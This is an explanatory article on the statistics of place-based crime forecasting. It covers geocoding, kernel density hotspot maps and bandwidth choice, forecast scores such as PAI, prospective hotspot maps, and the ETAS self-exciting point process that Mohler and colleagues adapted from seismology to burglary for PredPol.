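# Kernel density estimation and the ETAS self-exciting point process in crime forecasting, and how PredPol used them

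## Crime reports as points in space and time

Place-based crime forecasting uses the places and times of past crimes to estimate where further crimes are likely in the coming hours, days or weeks. It scores areas on a map, not individuals, and police forces use the scores to decide where to send patrols. The area is often a prediction box, a square of about 150 by 150 metres (500 by 500 feet) that software flags for one shift.

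Two statistical methods central to crime forecasting, kernel density estimation (KDE) and the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, start from a list of points, each with a place and a time. KDE spreads each past crime over its surroundings with a smooth function and adds up the results to map hotspots, which are small areas with much more recorded crime than the areas around them. ETAS comes from seismology. It combines a background rate of crime with a brief rise in risk near each new crime, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The company PredPol built its patrol forecasts on ETAS.

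### From a report to a point

A police database typically stores a burglary as one line. *Repeat burglary victimisation* (Johnson, 2008) used records from Merseyside, a county in north-west England. Each record had a reference number, the address as free text, the earliest and latest dates on which the offence could have happened, a grid coordinate accurate to one metre, and the victim's surname. Johnson removed duplicates and incomplete addresses, spelled out abbreviations such as "RD", and kept 50,691 burglaries from four years.

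Police record two times for a burglary because the house is usually empty when it happens, and the victim knows only when they left and when they got back. In the ten police data sets that Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues (2007) compared in *Space-Time Patterns of Risk*, the window between the two was usually a few hours, occasionally a day or two, and in rare cases several weeks. Treating the crime as a point requires a single time, so analysts choose one by convention. Johnson and colleagues always used the same end of the window, while Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, used the midpoint. Either choice matters little for questions about days or weeks, but it matters more when software issues a separate forecast for each shift.

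Geocoding turns the written address in a crime report into coordinates. In North America, the software usually interpolates, placing 150 Main Street halfway along the 100 block. Andresen, Malleson, Steenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum geocoding match rates*, describe an earlier check by the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, who found that interpolation put 5 to 7.5 per cent of addresses in the wrong census tract and more than half in the wrong land parcel. Interpolated points therefore usually fall in the right neighbourhood but often not at the right house. This affects any method that tries to distinguish a second burglary at one address from a burglary next door.

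Some addresses can't be converted to points because of a misspelling, a wrong abbreviation or a missing house number. The match rate is the share of addresses that are converted. Ratcliffe proposed 85 per cent as the minimum for a trustworthy map, and many later studies adopted that figure. Andresen and colleagues repeated his analysis in five cities in five countries and found that lower rates are usually enough, depending on the number of crimes and areas being analysed.

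Both studies assumed that addresses are missing at random, which is not always true. *Highest crime rate in L.A.?* (2009), a Los Angeles Times article, reported that the city police department's public crime map placed crimes at a default point near City Hall when its software could not read their addresses. Over six months 1,380 crimes, 4 per cent of all those on the map, landed there, making a quiet block look like the most dangerous in the city. The department told the newspaper that it did not deploy officers from that map. But a map that located the other 96 per cent correctly would have met the 85 per cent rule and still shown a false hotspot.

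### Intensity and the Poisson process

If an analyst counts reported crimes on a grid over the city, the counts and any statistics based on them depend on the position and size of the cells, and no grid is the correct one. Reinhart (2018), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, gives this as a main reason to model the points directly.

The quantity to model is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time and area at a given place and moment. Formally, for a place *s* and a time *t*,

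$$\lambda(s,t)=\lim_{\Delta s,\,\Delta t\to 0}\frac{E\left[\,N(\Delta s,\Delta t)\mid H_t\,\right]}{|B(s,\Delta s)|\;\Delta t}$$

Here *B*(*s*, Δ*s*) is a small disc of radius Δ*s* around *s*, |*B*| is its area, and *N* is the number of events inside the disc in the short interval Δ*t* after *t*. *H*ₜ is the history, everything recorded before *t*. The definition divides the expected number of events, given that history, by the area and the length of time, and lets both shrink towards zero.

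Mohler and colleagues used 5,376 burglaries that residents reported in an 18 by 18 kilometre part of Los Angeles over two years. If these burglaries were spread evenly, the intensity would be about 0.023 per square kilometre per day, and a single prediction box would have one burglary in a little over five years. Forecasting has a chance of working only because burglaries are spread very unevenly.

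The simplest model for such points is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate. If the rate is the same everywhere and at all times, the process is homogeneous. The number of events in any area over any period then follows the Poisson distribution: where *m* is the expected number, the probability of exactly *n* events is

$$P(n)=\frac{e^{-m}m^{n}}{n!}$$

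A box with an average of 0.1 burglaries a week has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one in a given week and about a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more. Across thousands of identical boxes, a few will have two or three by chance, so even randomly placed burglaries will look clustered on a map.

In an inhomogeneous Poisson process, the rate of events, or intensity, may vary from place to place. The expected number of events in an area is the intensity summed over that area and multiplied by the length of the period. The model can have arbitrarily sharp hotspots, but the events are still independent, so if the rate on a street is known, a burglary there yesterday doesn't change the forecast for tomorrow.

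### Concentration and near repeats

Crime is concentrated in few places. Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues (2024), in *Crime concentrations at micro places*, reviewed 47 papers from 35 years of research on street segments, the stretches of street between junctions. The median estimate was that half of all crime happened on 4.5 per cent of segments, with estimates ranging from 1.7 to 11 per cent.

Crime is concentrated on a small share of streets partly because there are fewer crimes than streets. If a city of 10,000 streets has 1,000 burglaries in a year, half of them will lie on 5 per cent of streets or fewer even if no street has more than one. Concentration is useful to a forecaster because it persists, and the criminologist David Weisburd's *Research Focus* page at George Mason University describes hotspots as relatively stable over time. An inhomogeneous Poisson process can describe a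 stable hotspot.

It cannot describe what tends to follow a burglary. Criminologists call another crime against the same target repeat victimisation, and a crime that happens soon after another one nearby a near repeat. Johnson and colleagues looked for near repeats with the Knox test, which dates from a 1964 study of whether childhood leukaemia might be contagious. The test compares every burglary with every other and counts the pairs that are close in both distance and time. To estimate how many such pairs would occur by chance, they shuffled the dates among the burglaries 999 times, kept the locations fixed, and recounted after each shuffle. They left out repeats at the same address.

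In the Wirral, part of Merseyside, 366 pairs of burglaries fell within 100 metres and 14 days of each other. When the dates were shuffled among the burglaries, the median count was 296, and no shuffle gave more than 366. Shuffling the dates keeps every location, so permanent differences in risk between streets cannot explain the excess. Johnson and colleagues found the pattern in all ten areas they studied, two in each of five countries. Homes within 200 metres of a burgled home faced a raised risk for at least two weeks.

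The effect is real but modest, since chance alone would have produced about four in five of the Wirral's close pairs. *Quantifying Crime Prevention Potential of Near-Repeat Burglary*, a study of ten US cities, cautions that statistically significant clustering does not necessarily give police a problem they can act on. For police, the important figure is the proportion of burglaries they could prevent.

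Criminologists have two explanations for why one burglary follows another, called flags and boosts. The flag explanation is that some targets are always riskier than others. A house with a hidden back door and no alarm attracts one burglar after another independently, and the first burglary only flags a risk that was already there. The boost explanation is that a burglary itself raises the risk of the next, most likely because the same offender comes back. Burglars who know the layout can return for what they left behind, or for the new television that replaced the stolen one.

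Flags alone can produce many repeat burglaries. In an invented town of 1,000 homes, 900 are each burgled once in a hundred years on average. The other 100 are more exposed and are each burgled once in ten years on average. The average risk is 1.9 per cent a year. A home that has just been burgled has a slightly better than even chance of being one of the exposed 100, so its risk is about 5.7 per cent a year, three times the average, even though no burglary in this town affects any other. This extra risk is the same in the fiftieth week after the burglary as in the first.

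In real data, the raised risk after a burglary fades quickly. Johnson's simulation of Merseyside burglaries could produce realistic concentration from differences between homes alone, but it also needed a boost to match the timing of repeats. Evidence about offenders also supports a boost. Ericsson interviewed 21 convicted burglars in the 1990s and found that 76 per cent had gone back to some houses between two and five times. *Examining the Boost Account for Repeat and Near Repeat Burglary in Canada* (2025) found that serial offending could plausibly explain much of the repeat and near-repeat burglary in Edmonton in 2007 and 2008.

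None of this rules out temporary flags. Scaffolding on a terrace, or a row of student houses over the holidays, would cause a burst of burglaries that fades without any burglar learning from the last job. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) stresses that lasting differences in risk and the after-effects of a crime are hard to tell apart in observational data, and that separating them takes statistical tests that estimate both together. The distinction matters in practice because a permanent flag calls for better locks or lighting, while a boost calls for a fast, short response.

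### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score a forecast against the crimes that police record afterwards. The hit rate is the share of all crimes that fall inside the flagged boxes. It is easy to understand, but flagging more boxes can raise it, and a forecast that flags the whole city scores 100 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged boxes in which someone reported a predicted crime during the shift.

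Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, introduced the predictive accuracy index (PAI) to correct the hit rate for the size of the flagged area:

$$\text{PAI}=\frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here *n* is the number of crimes in the flagged area, *N* the number in the whole city, *a* the flagged area and *A* the area of the city. Flagging areas at random gives a PAI of about 1. In an example from Chainey and colleagues, the flagged area contains 80 per cent of crimes and covers 40 per cent of the city, so the PAI is 2.

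The three scores can differ widely. In a hypothetical city of 20,000 boxes, for example, police record 20 burglaries and 200 crimes of all kinds during one shift, with no more than one crime in any box.

| Forecast | Boxes flagged | Crimes caught | Hit rate | Precision | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: burglary, few boxes | 100 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% | 10 |
| B: burglary, many boxes | 2,000 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.4% | 4 |
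| C: all crime, few boxes | 100 | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 5% | 5 |

Each forecast is the best of the three on one score. A seller could truthfully describe forecast A as ten times better than chance, while the officers who patrol its boxes would find nothing to report in 99 out of 100. There is no contradiction. When no box has two crimes, PAI is simply precision multiplied by the number of boxes per crime, which is 1,000 for burglary in this city and 100 for all crime. The rarer the crime, the more impressive a PAI can look beside a tiny precision. (One shift is also far too little to judge any forecast on: a single burglary a street away would have taken A's score to zero.)

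PAI also depends on how much of the map the forecast flags. By Weisburd and colleagues' medians, half of crime falls on 4.5 per cent of streets, a ratio of about 11, and a quarter falls on 1.25 per cent, a ratio of 20, even though the city and the crimes are the same. Two PAI values are comparable only if the forecasts flag similar shares of similar cities. PAI was still the dominant measure in practice when White and Hunt (2022) surveyed the alternatives in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*, despite advice in the field to use several measures together.

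These three scores count only reported crime. An unreported burglary is not counted even if the forecast flagged the right street, and an offence recorded only because an officer was in a flagged box can raise all three.

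## Kernel density hotspot maps

An inhomogeneous Poisson process has a rate at every place in the city, but a police force has only a list of crime locations. The usual way to estimate the rate from these locations is kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each crime, highest where the crime happened and falling away with distance.

Statisticians developed kernel density estimation for other purposes. Their older tool, the histogram, depends on where the bins begin, as does a count of crimes on a grid. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, plotted 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser in two histograms whose bins had the same width but different starting points, and the two plots could give a reader different ideas of how far apart the short and long eruptions are. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges avoided bins in an unpublished 1951 report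 by placing a box on each observation and adding up the boxes. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function* (1956) allowed shapes other than the box. Parzen's *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode* (1962) developed the theory further, and statisticians often call the method Parzen–Rosenblatt estimation.

### From points to a map

To make a hotspot map, an analyst lays a grid of equal square cells over the city, often with sides of 50 to 250 metres. The analyst then chooses a kernel, which is the shape of the bump, and a bandwidth, written *h*, which sets how far the bump spreads. For each cell, the software measures the distance from its centre to every crime, converts each distance into a contribution and adds these up. It then ranks the cells by total and flags the highest, perhaps the top 3 per cent.

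In symbols, the estimated intensity at the centre *s* of a cell is

$$\hat\lambda(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(d_i)$$

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from *s* to crime *i*, *n* is the number of crimes on record and *T* is the length of the period they cover. The kernel *K*ₕ has a total volume of one, so each crime adds exactly one crime to the map, however thinly the kernel spreads it. Crime analysts often leave out *T*, which gives crimes per square kilometre over the whole period and does not change the ranking of the cells.

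Two kernels are common. The Gaussian is the bell curve in two dimensions:

$$K_h(d)=\frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

The quartic is the usual one in crime mapping software:

$$K_h(d)=\frac{3}{\pi h^2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{h^2}\right)^2\ \text{for } d\le h,\quad 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

A Gaussian kernel is positive at every distance, so every crime in the city adds a little to the density of every cell. A quartic kernel is zero beyond the bandwidth, which reduces computation and leaves cells with no crimes within that distance at a density of exactly zero.

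### What the bandwidth does

With a quartic kernel and a bandwidth *h* of 300 metres, a burglary at the centre of a cell adds 3/π*h*², or 10.6 per square kilometre, to the cell's estimated density. A burglary 100 metres from the centre adds (1 − 1/9)², or 79 per cent, of that amount, and one 200 metres away adds (1 − 4/9)², or 31 per cent.

| Distance of the burglary from the centre | *h* = 150 m | *h* = 300 m | *h* = 600 m |
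|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 42.4 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 m | 13.1 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 200 m | 0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Density (burglaries per km²) | 55.5 | 22.3 | 7.3 |

For the same three burglaries, halving the bandwidth from 300 to 150 metres makes the density two and a half times as high. The central burglary's bump is four times as tall because it now covers a quarter of the area, and the burglary at 200 metres no longer contributes. None of these densities is the true one. If the three burglaries come from a 30-day record and the cell is 50 metres wide, a density of 22.3 means about one burglary in that cell every 18 months, and 55.5 means one about every seven months.

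Bandwidth matters to a patrol mainly because changing it alters the order of the cells as well as their scores. Suppose a second cell lies in the middle of a park, with no burglaries in it but four on the surrounding streets, each 150 metres from its centre. At a bandwidth of 300 metres the park cell scores 23.9 and outranks the cell with a burglary at its centre, but at 150 metres it scores zero.

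A very small bandwidth turns the map into a set of spikes at the addresses of past victims, and a very large one merges the hotspots into one broad mound over the middle of the city. Silverman shows both problems with 200 simulated points from a distribution with two peaks, where a narrow bandwidth produces false detail and a wide one makes the two peaks look like one.

The same bandwidth smooths by different amounts in different kernels. With a bandwidth of 150 metres, the three burglaries give a density of 15.6 under a Gaussian kernel and 55.5 under a quartic. The Gaussian's bandwidth is its standard deviation, so much of its volume lies further out, while a quartic with bandwidth *h* has a standard deviation of only about 0.35*h* in any direction. A 300-metre quartic therefore spreads a crime about as widely as a 106-metre Gaussian, and the two give this cell similar densities, 22.3 and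 25.6. The kernel's shape makes little difference once the standard deviations match.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Rosenblatt worked out what an analyst trades away with each choice. For observations along a line and a box that reaches a distance *h* on either side, the expected squared error of the estimate at a point is roughly

$$\frac{f}{2nh}+\frac{h^4}{36}\,(f'')^2$$

where *f* is the true density there and *f*″ is its curvature. The term with *n* is noise from having only a limited number of observations, and a wider box reduces it. The term with the curvature is blur, because a wide box flattens peaks and fills in valleys. The best *h* balances the two, and it shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −1/5. On a map, which has two dimensions, the power is −1/6, so an analyst needs 64 times as many crimes to justify half the bandwidth.

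The formula depends on the density that the analyst is trying to estimate, so it cannot give a bandwidth by itself. Many analysts use rules of thumb instead. Johnson, Bowers and colleagues (2009), in *Predictive Mapping of Crime by ProMap*, found no consensus on which rule to use. One rule sets the bandwidth to a tenth of the shorter side of the study area. Johnson and colleagues used 200 metres, following a suggestion by Ratcliffe, largely because many British crime analysts did the same.

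In Chainey and colleagues' tests of hotspot maps on London data, a program called Hotspot Detective by default set the cell size to 1/150 of the shorter side of the rectangle around the crimes. Its makers did not publish the bandwidth rule, but the bandwidth was almost always five times the cell size, or a thirtieth of the shorter side. For a year of burglaries, the bandwidth was 245 metres, whereas the one-tenth rule would have given about 735 metres.

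A default of this kind also narrows the bandwidth when data are scarce, when it should widen it. A single day's burglaries fill a smaller rectangle than a year's, so the program cut the bandwidth from 245 metres for the year to 190 metres for the day. By the −1/6 rule, a day of data needs a bandwidth about 2.7 times as wide as a year of data. For one day of street crime, the program chose 10 metres, which hardly smooths the data at all.

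An analyst can choose the bandwidth by cross-validation. The analyst sets aside part of the data, builds the map from the rest, and checks how high the density is where the missing crimes happened. In 20-fold cross-validation, the analyst does this 20 times for each bandwidth, leaving out a different twentieth of the data each time, and picks the bandwidth with the best overall score. Testing bandwidths on the same crimes used to build the map would always favor the narrowest one, which puts a spike at each crime.

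Mohler and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel for the long-term background part of their Los Angeles burglary model, and got about 300 metres. The bandwidth that put the most burglaries in the flagged cells was 130 metres. They attributed the difference to how sharply burglary changes from one neighbourhood to the next. Another reason is that cross-validation usually scores the likelihood, which gives a map a very low score if any crime happens where it had put almost no risk, and a wide bandwidth makes that less likely. A hit rate ignores everything outside the top cells. It is closer to the purpose of choosing patrol areas, but the researchers picked 130 metres using the same year of burglaries they then scored it on, so some of its advantage comes from being fitted to that year.

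In *Predictive Crime Mapping*, Rosser, Davies and colleagues (2016) studied 5,862 burglaries from a large British city. They built maps from the earlier crimes, chose the bandwidth by likelihood on the following 60 days, and scored the result on the 90 days after that. Their kernel gave less weight to burglaries that were older or farther away, and the best-fitting bandwidths were 610 metres and 55 days. Bandwidths below about 300 metres fitted very badly because they left enough burglaries out of reach of every earlier one to pull the score down sharply. Those burglaries had a density of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers gave each one a very low fixed score instead.

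The bandwidth can also vary across the map. In the variable kernel method described by Silverman, the width of each bump depends on the distance from that point to its *k*th nearest neighbour, so bumps are narrow in the crowded centre and broad on the outskirts. This removes some of the isolated bumps that single crimes leave on a fixed-bandwidth map. Mohler and colleagues used variable bandwidths for the KDE step in fitting their model, but found that a fixed bandwidth predicted better. A variable bandwidth can spread estimated burglary risk from a residential street into a commercial zone 100 metres away that has no homes, because the bumps widen where burglaries are sparse.

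### Cells, edges and empty ground

Cell size matters less than bandwidth, as long as the cells are small. Software normally calculates the density at the centre of each cell, so smaller cells make the map smoother without moving the hotspots. When cells are large compared with the bandwidth, this calculation can miss crimes inside the cell. The corner of a 250-metre cell is 177 metres from its centre, so a burglary there adds nothing to its own cell under a quartic kernel with a 150-metre bandwidth. Rosser and colleagues avoided this by averaging the density at 15 random points in each 150-metre square.

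A plain count of crimes per cell is different because only the cell size determines the smoothing. Chainey and colleagues made such maps with 250-metre cells and with cells as wide as Hotspot Detective's bandwidth (mostly 200 to 245 metres). For forecasts from one date, the average PAI was 2.00 with the 250-metre cells and 2.06 with the bandwidth-sized cells. From another date, it was 2.34 and 2.63, respectively.

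Kernel density maps underestimate crime near their edges. If crimes occur at 20 per square kilometre on both sides of a police force's boundary, but the force has records only for its own side, a cell on the boundary receives half the contributions it should and the map shows 10. Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by including burglaries from a 500-metre strip around their study area, which works where the neighbouring records exist. On a coast, the kernel spreads part of each seafront crime into the water even though no records are missing. Silverman's remedy for this kind of boundary is reflection, which adds a mirror image of every point near the edge, estimates the density from both sets, and folds the part that falls outside back in.

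A given crime cannot happen in many parts of a city. Johnson and colleagues studied home burglary in part of south Liverpool, where 29 per cent of the 50-metre cells contained no houses. They set those cells to zero on a map that also took account of the timing of burglaries. An officer would still have to search 14.4 per cent of cells to find half of the next week's burglaries, but the share needed to find 90 per cent of them fell from 55.4 to 48.9 per cent. Evidently few of the cells without houses had ranked near the top, and many had ranked further down.

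Removing empty cells doesn't help where a railway or river separates two streets that look close on the map. Rosser and colleagues therefore spread each burglary's risk along streets instead of across the plane. The risk falls with walking distance and splits equally at each junction among the streets leading onwards, so at a crossroads each of the three other streets gets a third of what is left.

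The comparison between the street map and a grid measured the length of road inside the flagged squares, so that officers would have the same amount of street to cover with either map. With 5 per cent of the network flagged, the street map captured about 20 per cent more burglaries than the grid. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the top-ranked grid squares contained no part of a top-ranked street. The comparison assumes that officers patrol every road in a square. If they drive down only one or two, the grid's real coverage is smaller, and the effect on its hit rate depends on which streets they choose.

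### How well hotspot maps predict

Crime analysts had adopted KDE partly because the maps look convincing, and earlier reviews had compared mapping methods mainly by eye. Chainey and colleagues asked which method's hotspots would have contained the most later crime. They used 52,844 crimes from Camden and Islington, adjoining London boroughs with busy shopping streets, large railway stations and a big open heath. The crimes were burglary of homes, street crime (robbery of personal property and theft from the person), theft from vehicles and theft of vehicles.

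They then chose two dates in 2003 for the test, 1 January and 13 March. They added 13 March, an ordinary Thursday in school term, because Christmas and New Year are not typical. For each date they made maps from ten periods of past crime, ranging from the day before to the whole previous year, and scored them against ten periods of later crime, ranging from one day to the rest of the year.

The four methods were KDE with a quartic kernel, counts in grid cells, counts in census areas of about 125 households, and ellipses that a program draws around clusters of points. For every method except the ellipses, a hotspot was any area in the highest of five classes.

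| Method | Average PAI from 1 January | Average PAI from 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | 2.90 | 3.41 |
| Counts in grid cells (two cell sizes) | 2.00–2.06 | 2.34–2.63 |
| Counts in census areas | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Ellipses (three settings) | 1.24–1.74 | 1.52–2.25 |

KDE scored highest for every type of crime on both dates, though sometimes narrowly. For theft from vehicles in January it scored 2.29, against 2.18 for the best ellipses.

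The methods flagged different shares of the two boroughs, so their PAI values are not strictly comparable. The area an ellipse covers is not fixed in advance, and the top class of a KDE map depends on that map's own values. Part of KDE's lead may come from flagging less ground. But KDE ran on the program's default settings throughout, including those odd bandwidths for a single day of crime, so a careful analyst might have got better results with it.

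Chainey and colleagues fixed the flagged share at 3 per cent of the area when they compared types of crime. They made KDE maps from three months of data and counted the crimes of January 2003.

| Type of crime | Average PAI of KDE, January / March | PAI with 3% flagged | Crimes caught with 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary of homes | 2.31 / 2.33 | 2.77 | 39 of 470 (8%) |
| Street crime | 4.68 / 4.59 | 6.59 | 91 of 460 (20%) |
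| Theft from vehicles | 2.29 / 3.66 | 3.98 | 115 of 962 (12%) |
| Theft of vehicles | 2.32 / 3.05 | 3.26 | 30 of 307 (10%) |

Results differ more between types of crime than between most of the methods. Chainey and colleagues attribute this to where the opportunities for each crime are. Street crime gathers around shops, bars and markets, which stay in the same places from year to year. Homes are nearly everywhere in these boroughs, and so are parked cars, because few houses have garages. The best common method left 92 per cent of the next month's burglaries outside the hotspots, and forecasters have built most of their more elaborate models for burglary.

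An ordinary hotspot map also gives every crime in its period equal weight, however recent. On a map made from a year of data, a burglary from eleven months ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Reinhart and Nagin (2017), in *A Spatio-Temporal Statistical Model of Crime Hotspots*, describe KDE as a way to find chronic rather than short-lived hotspots. An analyst can shorten the period to a week or two to catch a recent spate, but then the map has very few points. The boroughs Chainey and colleagues studied, for example, had about 17 burglaries a day in total.

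### The prospective hotspot map

Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004), in *Prospective Hot-Spotting*, kept the older crimes but gave them less weight. Their starting point was the near repeat. Each burglary adds to the score of the cells around it, and the addition fades with both distance and time. Mohler and colleagues give the weight as

$$g(t,d)=\frac{1}{(1+t)(1+d)}$$

Here *t* is the number of weeks since the burglary and *d* is the distance in half cell widths. A burglary more than two months old or more than 400 metres away has zero weight. A cell's score is the sum of the weights of the remaining burglaries.

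The three burglaries in the earlier example are 0, 100 and 200 metres from the centre of the cell. With 50-metre cells, these distances are 0, 4 and 8 half-widths, so the distance factors are 1, 1/5 and 1/9. If the burglary at the centre has just happened, the one at 100 metres is a week old and the one at 200 metres is seven weeks old, the score is 1 + 0.1 + 0.014, or about 1.11. Swapping the ages of the nearest and farthest burglaries lowers the score to 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.111, or about 0.34. KDE would give the cell the same density in both cases.

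Later papers define the weight slightly differently. Johnson and colleagues count distance in whole cells, which gives the burglary at 100 metres a factor of 1/3 instead of 1/5. Rosser and colleagues write the time factor as 1/*t*, which makes sense only if the current week counts as week one. These choices affect how much a recent burglary some distance away counts relative to an old one at the same location, so they can change which cells rank highest.

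Bowers and colleagues found that their map outperformed a traditional hotspot map and was most useful in the two days after a crime. Johnson and colleagues, who called the method ProMap, published a more demanding test in 2009. They made forecasts for nine separate weeks in the autumn of 1997, each from the previous two months of burglaries. To find half of a week's burglaries, an officer working down the ranked list would typically have had to search 16.9 per cent of the cells with KDE and 14.4 per cent with ProMap. Adding information about houses and roads lowered the ProMap figure to 12.6 per cent. Searching the cells in random order, starting with those containing houses, gave a figure of 34.3 per cent. Maps that ranked whole police beats by their burglary rates mostly did no better than chance.

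The gain over KDE is useful because each percentage point saved reduces the area to patrol by about a quarter of a square kilometre, but its cause is less clear. Johnson and colleagues report a statistical test against KDE only for the version of ProMap that included houses and roads, and their KDE map included neither. The bandwidths also differed. KDE used 200 metres, while ProMap's bandwidth came from a Knox test that had found clustering up to 500 metres. The 2.5-percentage-point difference between KDE and ProMap without houses and roads therefore combines the effect of weighting recent burglaries more heavily with the effects of a different bandwidth and kernel.

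Police have used such maps with mixed results. Rosser and colleagues describe a trial in the East Midlands of England in which officers found the maps useful, but reorganisation left the force without the staff time to act on them as planned, so nobody could tell whether they reduced crime. A system built on the same principles ran for a year in Greater Manchester. Burglary fell by 27 per cent in the area with extra patrols and by 10 per cent in the most similar area, while it rose by 7 per cent across the whole force. Comparing one area with one other is weak evidence, since burglary in a single district can vary a lot from year to year without any change in policing.

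The scores on a prospective map give only relative risk. A cell scoring 1.11 ranks above one scoring 0.34, but neither score is an expected number of burglaries. The kernel in an ordinary density map adds up to one for each recorded crime, but the prospective weight has no such constraint. Summed over all the 50-metre cells within 400 metres and over two months, the weights from a single burglary come to about 45. If they were read as forecasts of burglaries per cell per week, each burglary would lead to about 45 more. Rescaling could correct the total, but it would not give an expected count for a street with no recent burglaries.

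The prospective map gives a score of zero to any street with no burglaries within 400 metres in the past two months. A terrace that suffers three or four burglaries every year can therefore score the same as a playing field. Mohler and colleagues found that the map forecast burglaries in Los Angeles less well than their self-exciting model, and they attribute this to the map's lack of a background rate. The cut-offs that would have caught the most burglaries there were 200 metres and 39 weeks. With a time window that long, the map mostly picks out places where burglary is always high, as an ordinary hotspot map does.

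## The ETAS model: a background rate plus triggered crimes

A self-exciting point process combines the long-term rate of an ordinary hotspot map with a prospective map's response to recent crimes. Its intensity is a background rate, which does not depend on recent events, plus a temporary increase after each event.

### From Hawkes to earthquakes

The general model comes from the British statistician Alan Hawkes. Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, considered events in time only, with no locations, and gave them an intensity of the form

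$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}g(t-t_i)$$

Here μ is the background rate and the sum runs over every event before time *t*. The triggering kernel *g* gives the extra risk that one event adds at each later time, so an event ten days ago contributes *g*(10). The process is self-exciting because its past events raise its current rate. Hawkes suggested using it to model epidemics and the firing of neurons.

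He also pointed out that a process with an exponential kernel has the same average rate, and the same correlation between events at different times, as one in which events trigger nothing and the rate fluctuates for outside reasons. Nobody can tell the two apart from those statistics alone. Criminologists face the same problem when they try to tell boosts from temporary flags.

In 1988 Yosihiko Ogata, of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo, turned Hawkes's process into a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. Its first version also dealt only with time. Ogata, in *Space-Time Point-Process Models for Earthquake Occurrences* (1998), added locations. The intensity became a background rate μ(*x*, *y*) that varies across the map, plus a sum of kernels over past earthquakes. One of the kernels Ogata reviewed is

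$$g(t,x,y;M)=\frac{K_0}{(t+c)^p}\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(M-M_0)}}{(x^2+y^2+d)^q}$$

where *t* is the time since the earthquake, *x* and *y* are the distances east and north of it, and *M* is its magnitude. The constant *K*₀ scales the whole kernel up or down.

The exponential term makes larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. *M*₀ is the smallest magnitude in the data, and α sets how quickly the number of aftershocks grows with magnitude. In *Basic models of seismicity* (2011), Zhuang, Werner and colleagues fitted a space-time ETAS model to earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in central Japan between 1926 and 1995, and estimated α at 1.135. On that estimate, each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the number of direct aftershocks by about 3.1, so a magnitude 7 earthquake triggers about 30 times as many as a magnitude 4.

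The term (*t* + *c*)ᵖ makes the aftershock rate fall as a power of the time since the earthquake. Seismologists call this the modified Omori formula and derived it from records of aftershock sequences. The constant *c* keeps the rate finite at the instant of the earthquake. In central Japan, *c* was 0.04 days, or about an hour, and *p* was 1.15. Each tenfold increase in the time since the earthquake cuts the rate about fourteenfold. The rate falls steeply in the first hours and very slowly later, so about a quarter of an earthquake's direct aftershocks come more than a year after it.

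The last term works the same way for distance, where *d* keeps the rate finite at the epicentre and *q* sets how quickly it falls. Ogata compared several shapes for this decline using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A power law fitted better than a Gaussian, which drops to almost nothing within a few bandwidths. Reinhart says this suggests that earthquakes can trigger aftershocks far away.

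The model is called "epidemic" because any earthquake, including an aftershock, can trigger others, just as a person who caught a disease can pass it on. In the standard version, the magnitudes of background and triggered earthquakes come from the same distribution, so an aftershock can be larger than the earthquake that triggered it.

### What changed for crime

Mohler and colleagues applied the model to burglary in 2011. A burglary has no magnitude, so they dropped the term with α, and every burglary in the model triggered the same number of others on average. Seismologists had spent decades refining their kernel, but nobody had an equivalent of the Omori formula for burglary, so Mohler and colleagues assumed no formula for the kernel *g* and estimated its shape from the data.

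The third change was a background that could vary over time. The rate of background earthquakes in the standard model is constant, but burglary varies with the season and the day of the week, and is usually higher on weekdays, when people are at work. The intensity became

$$\lambda(t,x,y)=\nu(t)\,\mu(x,y)+\sum_{t_k<t}g(t-t_k,\;x-x_k,\;y-y_k)$$

Here μ(*x*, *y*) describes how the background rate differs from place to place, and ν(*t*) raises or lowers it across the whole area. Their product cannot represent a change in the background rate of only one neighbourhood. If burglars start to target a new housing estate, the model can account for the extra burglaries only as a higher long-term average there or as triggering.

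The kernel estimated from the Los Angeles data peaked sharply one to two days after a burglary. Mohler and colleagues attributed this to sprees in which the same burglar probably visited several neighbouring houses. A smaller bump at about seven days might reflect the weekly routines of burglars or victims. After seven to ten days, the extra risk fell to an intermediate level, stayed fairly flat for several hundred days, and then faded. Most direct repeats were at the same house, and the others were typically 50 to 100 metres away, more often along the street grid than diagonally across it.

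Later crime models mostly replaced this irregular curve with an exponential, which makes the model much easier to fit:

$$g(t)=\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega t}$$

The total of this function over all later times is θ, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. The constant ω sets how fast the extra risk fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the average delay between a crime and one it triggers is ten days, and the extra risk is half gone after seven days and 95 per cent gone after 30. An exponential decays at a single rate, so it cannot reproduce both a two-day peak and a plateau lasting most of a year. It also lacks the long tail of an aftershock sequence.

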